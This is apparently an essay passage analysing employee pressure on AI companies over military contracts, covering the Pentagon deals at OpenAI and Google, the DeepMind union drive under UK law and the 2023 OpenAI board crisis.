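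As the deadline approached, employees at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies' leaders to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

They described a coordination problem. Suppose Google and OpenAI would each refuse if it expected the other to refuse. If each thinks the other is about to sign, both sign, although both would have preferred to hold out. A list of names from the two companies could change those expectations. It could also bring in hesitant colleagues, as in the threshold model. The organisers lowered the risk of joining early by verifying signatures while letting people remain anonymous. But the list could not show the intentions of the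 executives, who were the ones negotiating.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter by the evening before the deadline. Soon afterwards, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the total above 450, with almost 400 of the names from Google, and it eventually came close to 1,000. But OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the Friday, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed and while the letter was still gaining signatures.

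### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI argued that its agreement protected the same limits as Anthropic's, and did so better. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI controlled, and its security-cleared engineers would be involved. The company published some of the contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and critics soon found a gap. The ban on surveillance covered only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", which arguably left out data that anyone can buy from a broker.

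Customers boycotted ChatGPT and staff objected internally. Chief executive Sam Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X and approached the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, to rework the contract. On Monday 2 March, Altman told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The company announced new terms the same day.

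| | Terms published on 28 February | Terms after 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional use for domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | The Pentagon accepts that the ban covers deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal information |
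| Intelligence agencies | Allowed, subject to existing law | The Pentagon says its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a further agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The clause on bought data closed the most obvious gap, but other doubts remained. The ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so its effect depends largely on how officials or a court would treat an analysis that swept up Americans' data while looking for something else. The promise about the NSA appears only in OpenAI's description of what the Pentagon had affirmed, not in the two clauses OpenAI published. The parties also had not formally signed the new language when Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) first described it.

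It is hard to say how much of this the staff achieved. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said it had become clear over the weekend that the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new forms of legal surveillance, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. That sounds more like persuasion than a threat. Staff pressure was probably one cause among several, since customers and outside lawyers were making the same point at the same time. It also succeeded on a part of the contract that the Pentagon was prepared to give up. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

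Two of the best-known acts of dissent had less to do with the change. On 9 March, a week after OpenAI announced the new terms, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the supply-chain designation, which they warned would damage American competitiveness. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over surveillance and autonomous weapons, saying these lines "deserved more deliberation than they got". The March amendment addressed surveillance but left the weapons clause unchanged.

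### Google's classified Gemini contract

Google had returned to defence work well before 2026. It had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplied its Gemini models to the Pentagon's three million personnel for unclassified tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In February 2025 it removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. It still had to decide whether to allow Gemini on classified networks under the terms that Anthropic had refused.

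Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to prevent this from inside the company and later published a detailed account. Turner assumed that Google could easily do without 100 ordinary research engineers, but not without a few people who were very hard to replace. The most promising of these was Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini, who had pledged in 2018 never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to oppose the deal.

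Turner wanted Dean to act alone, although several senior employees had signalled that they would back him. Turner reasoned that if a group of senior people threatened to leave, Google could offer some of them retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million. Once a few had accepted, the rest would doubt one another and stay. Google could not divide a single person in this way, but the plan then depends entirely on what that person is willing to do.

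Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract language and rules for a review body, so that Dean would have something specific to demand. The body would have seven seats, two of them held by Google's cloud business, and could delay a contract by at most ten days. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose each time they did. Dean did not take up an offer to lead the body. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who passed Turner on to their subordinates and never gave an assessment. Meanwhile, senior managers kept telling Turner that Google's leaders shared these concerns and would not accept an "all lawful use" deal.

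Turner infers from the weakness of the final contract that Dean never threatened to leave. That may be right, but the contract would look the same if Dean had threatened privately and Pichai had refused. Dean left Google that summer, and no public evidence connects the departure to the Pentagon.

In a broader protest, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). They argued that a complete refusal was the only way to be sure, because Google cannot see how its models are used on a network cut off from the internet. They sent the letter on Monday 27 April. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google signed the contract at four o'clock that afternoon. The letter had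 around 1,000 signatures a week later, but by then the signers were asking Google to abandon a contract it had already signed.

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful governmental purpose". It describes the system as "not intended for", and one that "should not" be used for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote in an X post quoted by Transformer that "should not", unlike "shall not", creates no enforceable obligation. Google also gave up any right to veto lawful government decisions and agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

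Suppose a military analyst asks Gemini to rank a million Americans by how likely they are to join a protest, using data bought from brokers, and a filter blocks the request. If the analysis is lawful, the Pentagon can ask Google to change the filter, and on Bullock's reading Google has to comply. Under its published terms, OpenAI could keep its filter and cite a clause prohibiting the analysis. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has released only part of its contract and that other parts might weaken those assurances.

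Google did not announce the deal to its staff. Turner heard about it in a group chat at 11:45 p.m. The closest Google came to a notice was an internal newsletter item from Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, expressing support for a "consensus" on lawful uses of AI. After the news broke, Walker defended military work in a memo, and management did not reopen the contract.

### Why Google yielded in 2018 and not in 2026

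The later protest involved a much smaller share of staff. Almost 5 percent of the workforce had supported the Maven letter. Alphabet employed nearly 200,000 people by 2026, so 600 signatures were about 0.3 percent and 1,000 were about 0.5 percent. Matching the earlier share would have taken almost 10,000 signatures.

But the percentage of staff who sign doesn't predict the outcome very well. When the "We Will Not Be Divided" letter had about 450 names, only about 50 were from OpenAI, which had fewer than 10,000 employees. That is also around half a percent, and OpenAI amended its contract within days. The percentage matters less if the signers include the people who build the product, as they did at both companies.

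#### Organising had become harder and riskier

One reason for the smaller numbers is that Google had made organising harder. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed Laura Nolan, a former employee who shares the reporter's surname and had resigned over Maven. Laura Nolan said Google responded to that protest by restricting internal communication, shutting down many mailing lists and closing its internal social network. The reporter also spoke to a DeepMind researcher, who said some colleagues had never heard of the 2026 letter and many did not know about the contract.

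People worked around the restrictions. In February 2026, for example, Turner posted a message about the Pentagon's demands in a discussion channel for DeepMind staff, and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. Turner understood that Google disapproved of organising openly in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately about the petition to Dean. This method can produce 250 signatures in a day or two among people who share a channel, but it is a poor way to reach 10,000 people across a global company.

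Employees also had more reason to fear dismissal. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to Israel's government. When staff protested against it in 2024, Google fired more than two dozen of them. Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence, while the protesters objected that it supported Israeli operations in Gaza and the West Bank. The dismissals showed other employees that they could lose their jobs for protesting. In a threshold model, that risk matters most for the people who would otherwise have acted first.

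A customer can also use a contract to protect itself against a supplier's staff. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that the Nimbus contract prevents Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies, so even if employees had convinced Pichai, he could not simply have turned the service off.

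Layoffs also weakened staff, though unevenly. Laura Nolan said that cost-cutting across the industry had reduced workers' leverage, and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. The law professor Andrias argues in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that the people who build AI models do have leverage, because they are expensive to hire and difficult to replace. Both can be right, since layoffs probably reduced the number of ordinary engineers willing to sign, which was the main strength of the Maven protest. Layoffs did much less to the bargaining power of senior Gemini researchers, most of whom did not use it.

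#### The missing pledge

When Google removed its weapons pledge in 2025, staff lost their simplest argument. Under the 2018 principles, an employee could have pointed to a published rule and asked how the Pentagon contract complied with it. By April 2026, that rule had been replaced by a test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. The Next Web reported that Google had given global competition in AI as a reason for the change. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, maintained afterwards that "nothing's changed about our principles".

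Google still turned down some military work. On 11 February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its submission had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that records show the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. So the pledge was not the only thing keeping Google out of weapons projects. But such a review needs a particular use to examine, such as a drone swarm, which reviewers can see may be a weapon. Under a general licence for classified work, reviewers have no list of uses to weigh, and Google will not learn later what most of the uses were.

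#### The price of saying no

In 2018 Google could satisfy its staff by letting Maven, a small contract, expire. The company gave up some expected growth, but no official threatened to punish it. Satisfying staff in 2026 would have meant rejecting terms that the Pentagon was demanding of every AI supplier, weeks after the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers.

The earlier condition for a successful threat, p × L > C, shows how much this can matter. Let V be the value of the contract, g the chance that the government retaliates against a refusal and R the damage if it does. The cost of conceding to staff is then

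C = V + g × R

In the earlier example, the contract was worth $50 million and a walkout would cost $400 million. A 10 percent chance of retaliation that would cost $5 billion adds $500 million to C, raising it to $550 million. The executives then keep the contract even if they are certain that the engineers will leave.

These numbers are invented, but Google did have a lot to lose. In an internal memo, Turner cited the company's many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it. But by late April the threat was weaker than it had looked in February. The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models while the lawsuit continued, and a federal judge had called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Walker defended the deal on other grounds in a memo, so it is only an inference that fear played a part.

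The "We Will Not Be Divided" letter was an attempt to make it less risky for any one company to refuse the Pentagon's terms. The government could blacklist one supplier and buy from the others, but it could hardly blacklist all of them. Once OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the terms, a refusal by Google would have left it exposed to blacklisting alongside Anthropic. Refusing would also have achieved less, since the military already had other models. But the military had alternatives to Google for Maven too, which Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir were able to continue, so their availability cannot explain the different outcome. The difference was that Google could now describe the contested terms as normal for the industry.

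The 2018 protest was still affecting the negotiations in March 2026. Some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and the brief that Dean and other employees signed added to their worry that it might pull out again, according to New York Times reporting that Turner quotes. Staff may have delayed the deal in this way. They may also have made its terms worse, because a customer that fears a staff revolt at its supplier has good reason to deny the supplier a veto. There is no direct evidence that staff affected the terms in this way.

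#### Google's own reasons

Google had political as well as commercial reasons for the contract. Walker argued in his memo that staying engaged with governments, including on national security, would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies. Hassabis similarly said that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. If China's military is going to use advanced AI, the United States could become weaker without anyone becoming safer if the most capable American companies refuse military work.

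Another argument for leaving the limits to the law is democratic. Voters can remove a government that misuses surveillance, and courts can restrain it, but nobody elects Pichai or the employees who wrote to him. Much of the work is also likely to be mundane. Even the DeepMind researcher who criticised the deal to Fortune said models like Gemini are too slow and large to run on a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for later systems. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

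These are good reasons to supply the Pentagon, but weaker reasons to do so without enforceable limits. OpenAI also wanted to work with the military, and its amended contract shows that the Pentagon would accept a firmer surveillance clause if a company asked for one. Google signed eight weeks later without that clause. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain this well, since asking for terms that a rival already has is a modest request.

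A better explanation is that Google faced less public pressure. OpenAI made its deal in the middle of Anthropic's crisis, and customers punished it at once. Google stayed out of the quarrel and signed after much of the attention had passed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Fortune that the Google agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's and was disappointed that it had attracted less debate. The staff's demand may also have mattered, because they asked Google to refuse all classified work, which left managers little to offer as a compromise. Turner signed the letter but thought it drew the line in the wrong place. His own proposal would have allowed uses such as missile defence, but Google did not pursue it either.

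What Google stood to lose by refusing therefore explains fairly well why it signed, and weak public pressure helps explain why the terms were so loose. The restrictions on organising contributed to both results, since a letter with 10,000 names, sent a month earlier, would have been harder to ignore and attracted more coverage. It is doubtful that even such a letter would have been enough, given what the government had just done to Anthropic.

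After the signing, some of the opponents left. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, resigned and said that management had "lost its moral compass". Turner's last day was 9 June, according to Turner's shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026). Others stayed and sought stronger collective pressure, and in May DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, stopped work the day after the contract became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. That month, almost six months after the contract took effect, several colleagues told the BBC that they had left or were leaving over military work.

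## The union campaign at Google DeepMind in London

Google was not obliged to respond to the petitions against its military contracts. A DeepMind software developer quoted in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) said that two petitions had each drawn hundreds of signatures and that managers ignored both. Some London staff now want a recognised union, which Google would be legally required to negotiate with. No other developer of leading AI models has a recognised union.

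### From a members' vote to a formal application

The campaign began after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. That year about 300 London staff were trying to unionise through the Communication Workers Union (CWU), according to Tech Edition's *DeepMind team in London seeks to unionise over AI concerns*. The CWU and the union Unite also sought recognition across all of Google's British offices, but for more conventional reasons. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cited the mass layoffs of 2023 and concerns about pay and grievance procedures. This wider effort had not won recognition by May 2026.

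In spring 2026 the CWU's members at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98 percent were in favour. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* dates the vote to April and links it to reports that Google was close to signing the Gemini contract. Only union members took part, so the result is weak evidence of their colleagues' views. If 300 people voted, for example, the 294 in favour would be about a quarter of the staff the union would represent.

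*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) lists the members' four main demands. They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. A DeepMind employee writing in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* added a more traditional aim, assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

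In early May the unions wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, and gave the company ten working days to recognise them or agree to mediated talks. Google declined on 19 May but offered to meet through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) reported that the two sides had 20 working days to negotiate and could agree to extend that period.

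The meetings produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the matter to HR staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that rules on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting.

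The organisers expect a ballot within months, but it had no date at the beginning of December. Recognition cases can take more than a year. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and in June 2026 the Central Arbitration Committee declared in its *Recognition Decision* (2026) that the union was not entitled to it.

### Who votes, and how many votes are enough

A British union can use statutory recognition to make an unwilling employer bargain with it. The union first proposes a bargaining unit, the group of workers it would negotiate for, whether or not they are members. Bot Mutiny puts the DeepMind unit at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn (2026) gives 1,200 in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*.

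If the employer disputes the unit, the CAC may decide its boundaries, according to A&O Shearman's *Checklist preparing for a UK trade union recognition request* (2026). Those boundaries can determine whether a claim goes ahead, because at least 10 percent of the unit must already belong to the union (A&O Shearman, *Lowering the bar UK union recognition gets easier*). A unit of 1,200 would need 120 members, while one containing all of Google's roughly 7,000 British employees would need 700.

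The remaining requirements for recognition became easier to meet on 6 April 2026. Unions no longer have to show in advance that most workers are likely to support them, as the government explained in *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). In a ballot, they now need only a simple majority of the votes cast. Previously, their supporters also had to make up at least 40 percent of the whole bargaining unit. If 500 of DeepMind's 1,200 staff vote, 251 votes in favour are now enough for recognition, compared with 480 under the old rules.

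The organisers told Steinhorn that they hope more than half the office will vote. They don't legally need that many, but a union that wins with 251 votes would have trouble convincing Google that most of the office would join a strike.

A secret ballot also removes much of the difficulty that Granovetter described. An employee who would sign an open letter only after 200 colleagues had signed it can vote yes without knowing what anyone else has done. The organisers have also kept their names out of the press, partly to imitate a Serbian student movement that had no public leader.

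### Pay, hours and holidays

Even if the unions win recognition, Google will have to negotiate on much less than the organisers want. The recognition rules in the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 define collective bargaining as negotiations on "pay, hours and holidays", and expressly exclude the Act's other definition. The government's notice about the April 2026 reforms mentions no change to this, and Google named the same three subjects when it turned the unions down in May.

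DeepMind now argues that staff can negotiate over these subjects but not over which contracts and technologies they work on, according to the employees Steinhorn interviewed. DeepMind is right about what the union can compel, because the CAC cannot order Google to discuss the Pentagon. The CAC can impose a bargaining procedure if the two sides fail to agree on one, but only for the three subjects. Google could also negotiate over pay for months and still reject the union's proposals.

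The Act allows the parties to add other subjects by agreement, before or after recognition, and a union might be able to secure this by making a concession on pay. Suppose the 1,200 staff earn £200,000 each on average, so that a 1 percent rise costs £2.4 million a year. The union could give up that rise in return for the right of staff to refuse work on military projects. Google might think this worthwhile, since it would keep all its contracts. The same concession would be very unlikely to persuade Google to end a Pentagon contract.

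Recognition would give the union a few other rights. Google would have to consult it on collective redundancies and, if the union asked, on health and safety and training, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The union could also request information for use in bargaining and ask the CAC to order Google to disclose it. As long as Google has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, the right to information probably would not cover the terms of the Gemini contract.

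### What a right to refuse would change

An individual right to refuse work is probably the easiest of the main demands for Google to accept, because managers could give the work to other staff. It would therefore do little to change who uses Gemini. If 40 engineers declined to adapt the model for a military customer, 40 others could do it. The right would affect the contract only if so many people used it that Google ran out of willing staff with the necessary skills.

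It would also be hard to say which work it covered. The employee writing for ZNetwork acknowledged that AI models generalise beyond the setting they were trained for, so people can contribute to military uses without intending to. A researcher who makes Gemini better at reasoning may never receive a military assignment to turn down. To keep this work from the Pentagon, the researcher would have to stop improving Gemini.

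### Research strikes

In a research strike, staff would collectively abstain from work that they expected to improve core products significantly, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They might stop work on the next version of Gemini but keep existing services running and continue with, say, weather forecasting. DeepMind staff have discussed a research strike but have not called one. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union drive before resigning, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous maintenance, but she did not suggest that one was close.

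There are no public estimates of what a research strike would cost Google. The loss would depend on how long the strike delayed a better product. Suppose an improved Gemini would earn $20 million a week and a strike in London would delay it by four weeks, losing Google $80 million. Executives who expected the strike to go ahead would rather drop a $50 million contract than face it. If colleagues in California took over enough of the work to cut the delay to two weeks, the loss would fall to $40 million and the executives would keep the contract. This is a real possibility because the combined team that develops Gemini extends well beyond London.

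Staff who join a research strike give up less than those who resign, since they keep their jobs and their stock continues to vest unless Google dismisses them. But research often goes weeks without a useful result, so managers may not notice if staff quietly hold back good ideas. To put pressure on Google, the strikers would have to announce the strike, which would expose them to lost pay or dismissal.

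Their legal protection would depend on the purpose of the strike. A union is normally immune from being sued over industrial action only if it is pursuing a trade dispute and has followed the required procedures. Under Part V of the same Act, a trade dispute must relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work and duties. This list is broader than the three subjects of compulsory bargaining, so staff may be able to strike lawfully over something that Google has no duty to negotiate.

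Legal protection for strikes probably does not cover a strike over the employer's choice of customer. In a 1983 Court of Appeal case, telephone engineers said their dispute was about fear of redundancies. XpertHR's *Industrial action* reports that the judges examined the union's documents and letters and concluded that it probably could not show that this fear, rather than political objections to government policy, was behind the dispute. Google's lawyers would have plenty of similar material. Chadfield, for example, said publicly that the workers could demand that their employer "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts".

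Applied to the DeepMind demands, the two definitions give roughly these results:

| Demand | Must Google bargain over it? | Could a strike over it be a trade dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| End contracts with the American and Israeli militaries | No | Probably not |
| Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | No | Probably not |
| Create an independent ethics body | No | Doubtful, unless the body mainly handles disputes about staff's own duties |
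| Let individuals refuse work on moral grounds | No | Probably, because it concerns their duties |
| Limit redundancies caused by automation | No, but Google must consult on collective redundancies | Probably, because it concerns dismissals |

To stay within the law, a union would therefore do better to strike for the right to refuse than for an end to the Pentagon contract. It would not need the company to recognise it first, but it would have to ballot its members. In February 2026, at least half of those entitled to vote had to take part, but the government planned to drop this threshold and require only a majority of those voting, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Trade unions*. Researchers who stopped work without the union's backing would have much less legal protection, because employees dismissed during unofficial action generally cannot claim unfair dismissal.

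### Google's position and the staff who disagree

Google has said it prefers to deal with employees directly. After the November application, its spokesperson Tom Hewett told WIRED that the company had listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed" and had acted in good faith throughout. The organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind at first argued that unions were undemocratic, but they described managers as "timid" and reluctant to push too hard against the campaign.

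Hewett's remark is the clearest public evidence that some staff oppose the union, but it does not show how many do or why. A recognised union would negotiate pay for the whole unit, including people who think Google should supply democratic governments with AI. Those people might not want a union with the opposite aim to represent them, even if it could legally bargain only over their pay. Others may be content with their pay and see little use in a union that cannot make Google discuss anything else.

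Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reported that another union, Prospect, obtained an agreement in early November to speak to Google's British staff, days after new rules on workplace access took effect. Prospect had no part in the DeepMind application, and the agreement does not give it the right to bargain for anyone.

### How American law differs

Most of Google's AI staff outside Britain would gain nothing directly from a ballot in London. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". That is broader than the British list and might include a right to refuse certain assignments, but it generally doesn't cover what the company sells or to whom. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court gave product type and design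 as examples of management decisions that affect employment only indirectly. An employer may choose to discuss these decisions, but a union cannot insist on them as a condition of agreeing to a contract.

American staff have had the Alphabet Workers Union since 2021. Alphabet does not recognise it as a bargaining partner, though the union has won some gains for contractors, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*. Its members can campaign together and publicise their objections, but Alphabet has no duty to negotiate with them, even over pay.

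## The OpenAI staff letter that reversed a board decision, November 2023

OpenAI's staff had no union in November 2023, but they helped overturn a decision that only the company's board could make. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. Nearly every employee then threatened to leave. By the following Tuesday night Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

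Most of the detailed evidence about these five days comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman and the company for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission, and the case reached trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, but most had something to gain or lose. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, still owned a stake in the company worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The former directors were defending the decision that had ended their time on the board.

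### The board's power to dismiss Altman

The non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and still does, had a six-member board. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, worked for the company. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre.

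Any four of the six directors could dismiss Altman. They had no legal obligation to shareholders and, according to SemiAnalysis, did not discuss the decision with any investor, including Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a non-profit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer to appear as an expert, but the staff who protested did not deny that the directors had this power when they attacked how it was used.

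### Sutskever's memo

Before the vote, Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever wrote it after he had described the problems to the directors and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked for supporting screenshots. Sutskever thought they should dismiss Altman.

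The memo was an unusual attempt at upward influence because Sutskever reported to Altman as an employee but also had a vote as a director. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had no vote.

Sutskever also relied on Murati for claims he had not checked. For example, he wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, citing a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He described what Altman had supposedly said about the lawyer Jason Kwon's view of a safety review without speaking to Kwon. He testified that it had not occurred to him to question the people he named. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but did not know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical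 importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

The claims were second-hand, but Murati later supported part of the case in her own deposition. She said that Altman had once falsely claimed that lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*. Toner had other grounds for distrust, having learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to courtroom reporting by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

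The case against Altman succeeded at first because Sutskever and Murati needed to convince very few people. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". After that, his own vote and those of three outside directors were enough. He sent a memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, fearing that Altman would make the discussions "disappear". The four directors relied partly on the memo when they voted 4–0 to dismiss him, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported.

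### From the dismissal to the letter

On a video call that Friday, the board told Altman he was fired. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", as OODA Loop quoted it. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company, as did two senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor.

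Sutskever had not expected staff "to feel strongly either way", but by Saturday night most of them, including Murati, had publicly backed Altman and Brockman. Sutskever avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not at first know that Microsoft planned to take in Altman's supporters, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

The executives met the board and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner said it would be consistent, and that she put it more directly than that. The non-profit existed to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and the company was a means to that end, so a board could in principle conclude that humanity would be better off without the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be right, but he did not think they had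 arisen. To people who had spent years building OpenAI, Toner's reply sounded as if the board did not care whether their work survived, and the staff letter quoted it as a grievance.

The directors also explored a merger with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI in 2020. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday the board spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He recalled being "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. Anthropic had its own managers and researchers, so a merger might have let the directors keep OpenAI running without Altman's supporters.

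On Sunday night the board rejected Altman's return and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive in Murati's place. Shortly after midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft. His announcement came about six and a half hours before The Information reported the staff letter, according to time stamps in the outlet's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*.

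The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman's new group at Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They said they would do this "imminently" unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

Published signature counts differ mainly because reporters took them at different times. More than 500 people had signed by Monday morning, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* put the number above 730 later that day. By the end of Monday it was 747 out of 770 employees, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). This is the best available total, although it comes from unnamed people with direct knowledge. A figure of 702 also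 circulates, but it comes from a leaked copy that staff were still signing.

Sutskever also signed the letter, but the three outside directors still had a majority without him and were ready to test whether staff would leave. On Tuesday they agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed, so staff did not get the resignation of the whole board that they had demanded. Bret Taylor, one of the two people staff had suggested, became chair, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined.

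### Why the case against Altman collapsed

The memo had been kept secret so that Altman would not see it, but this also kept the evidence from everyone whose support the board needed next. On Friday evening the directors had to persuade hundreds of employees that the dismissal was justified, and they offered only a sentence about candour. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the reasons behind it.

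The memo's second-hand claims made it difficult for the directors to explain their decision more fully. If they had published the memo, Lightcap, Kwon and others could have disputed passages that nobody had checked with them. Interviewing those people beforehand might have given the directors witnesses whom staff trusted, or shown that parts of the case were weak, but it would also have risked a leak to Altman.

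Murati's change of sides was especially damaging to the board. She wanted Altman back that weekend, although she had supplied much of the evidence against him and still thought in 2026 that he had undermined her. She testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever also stood by his concerns, but criticised his fellow directors for rushing, lacking experience and accepting poor legal advice.

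In the game-theoretic version of Hirschman's argument, open conflict breaks out when one side misjudges the other. Sutskever had long heard from a senior colleague who was unhappy with Altman. He learned little from this about the views of several hundred more junior employees, most of whom had never dealt with the behaviour he was describing.

### What made the threat to leave credible

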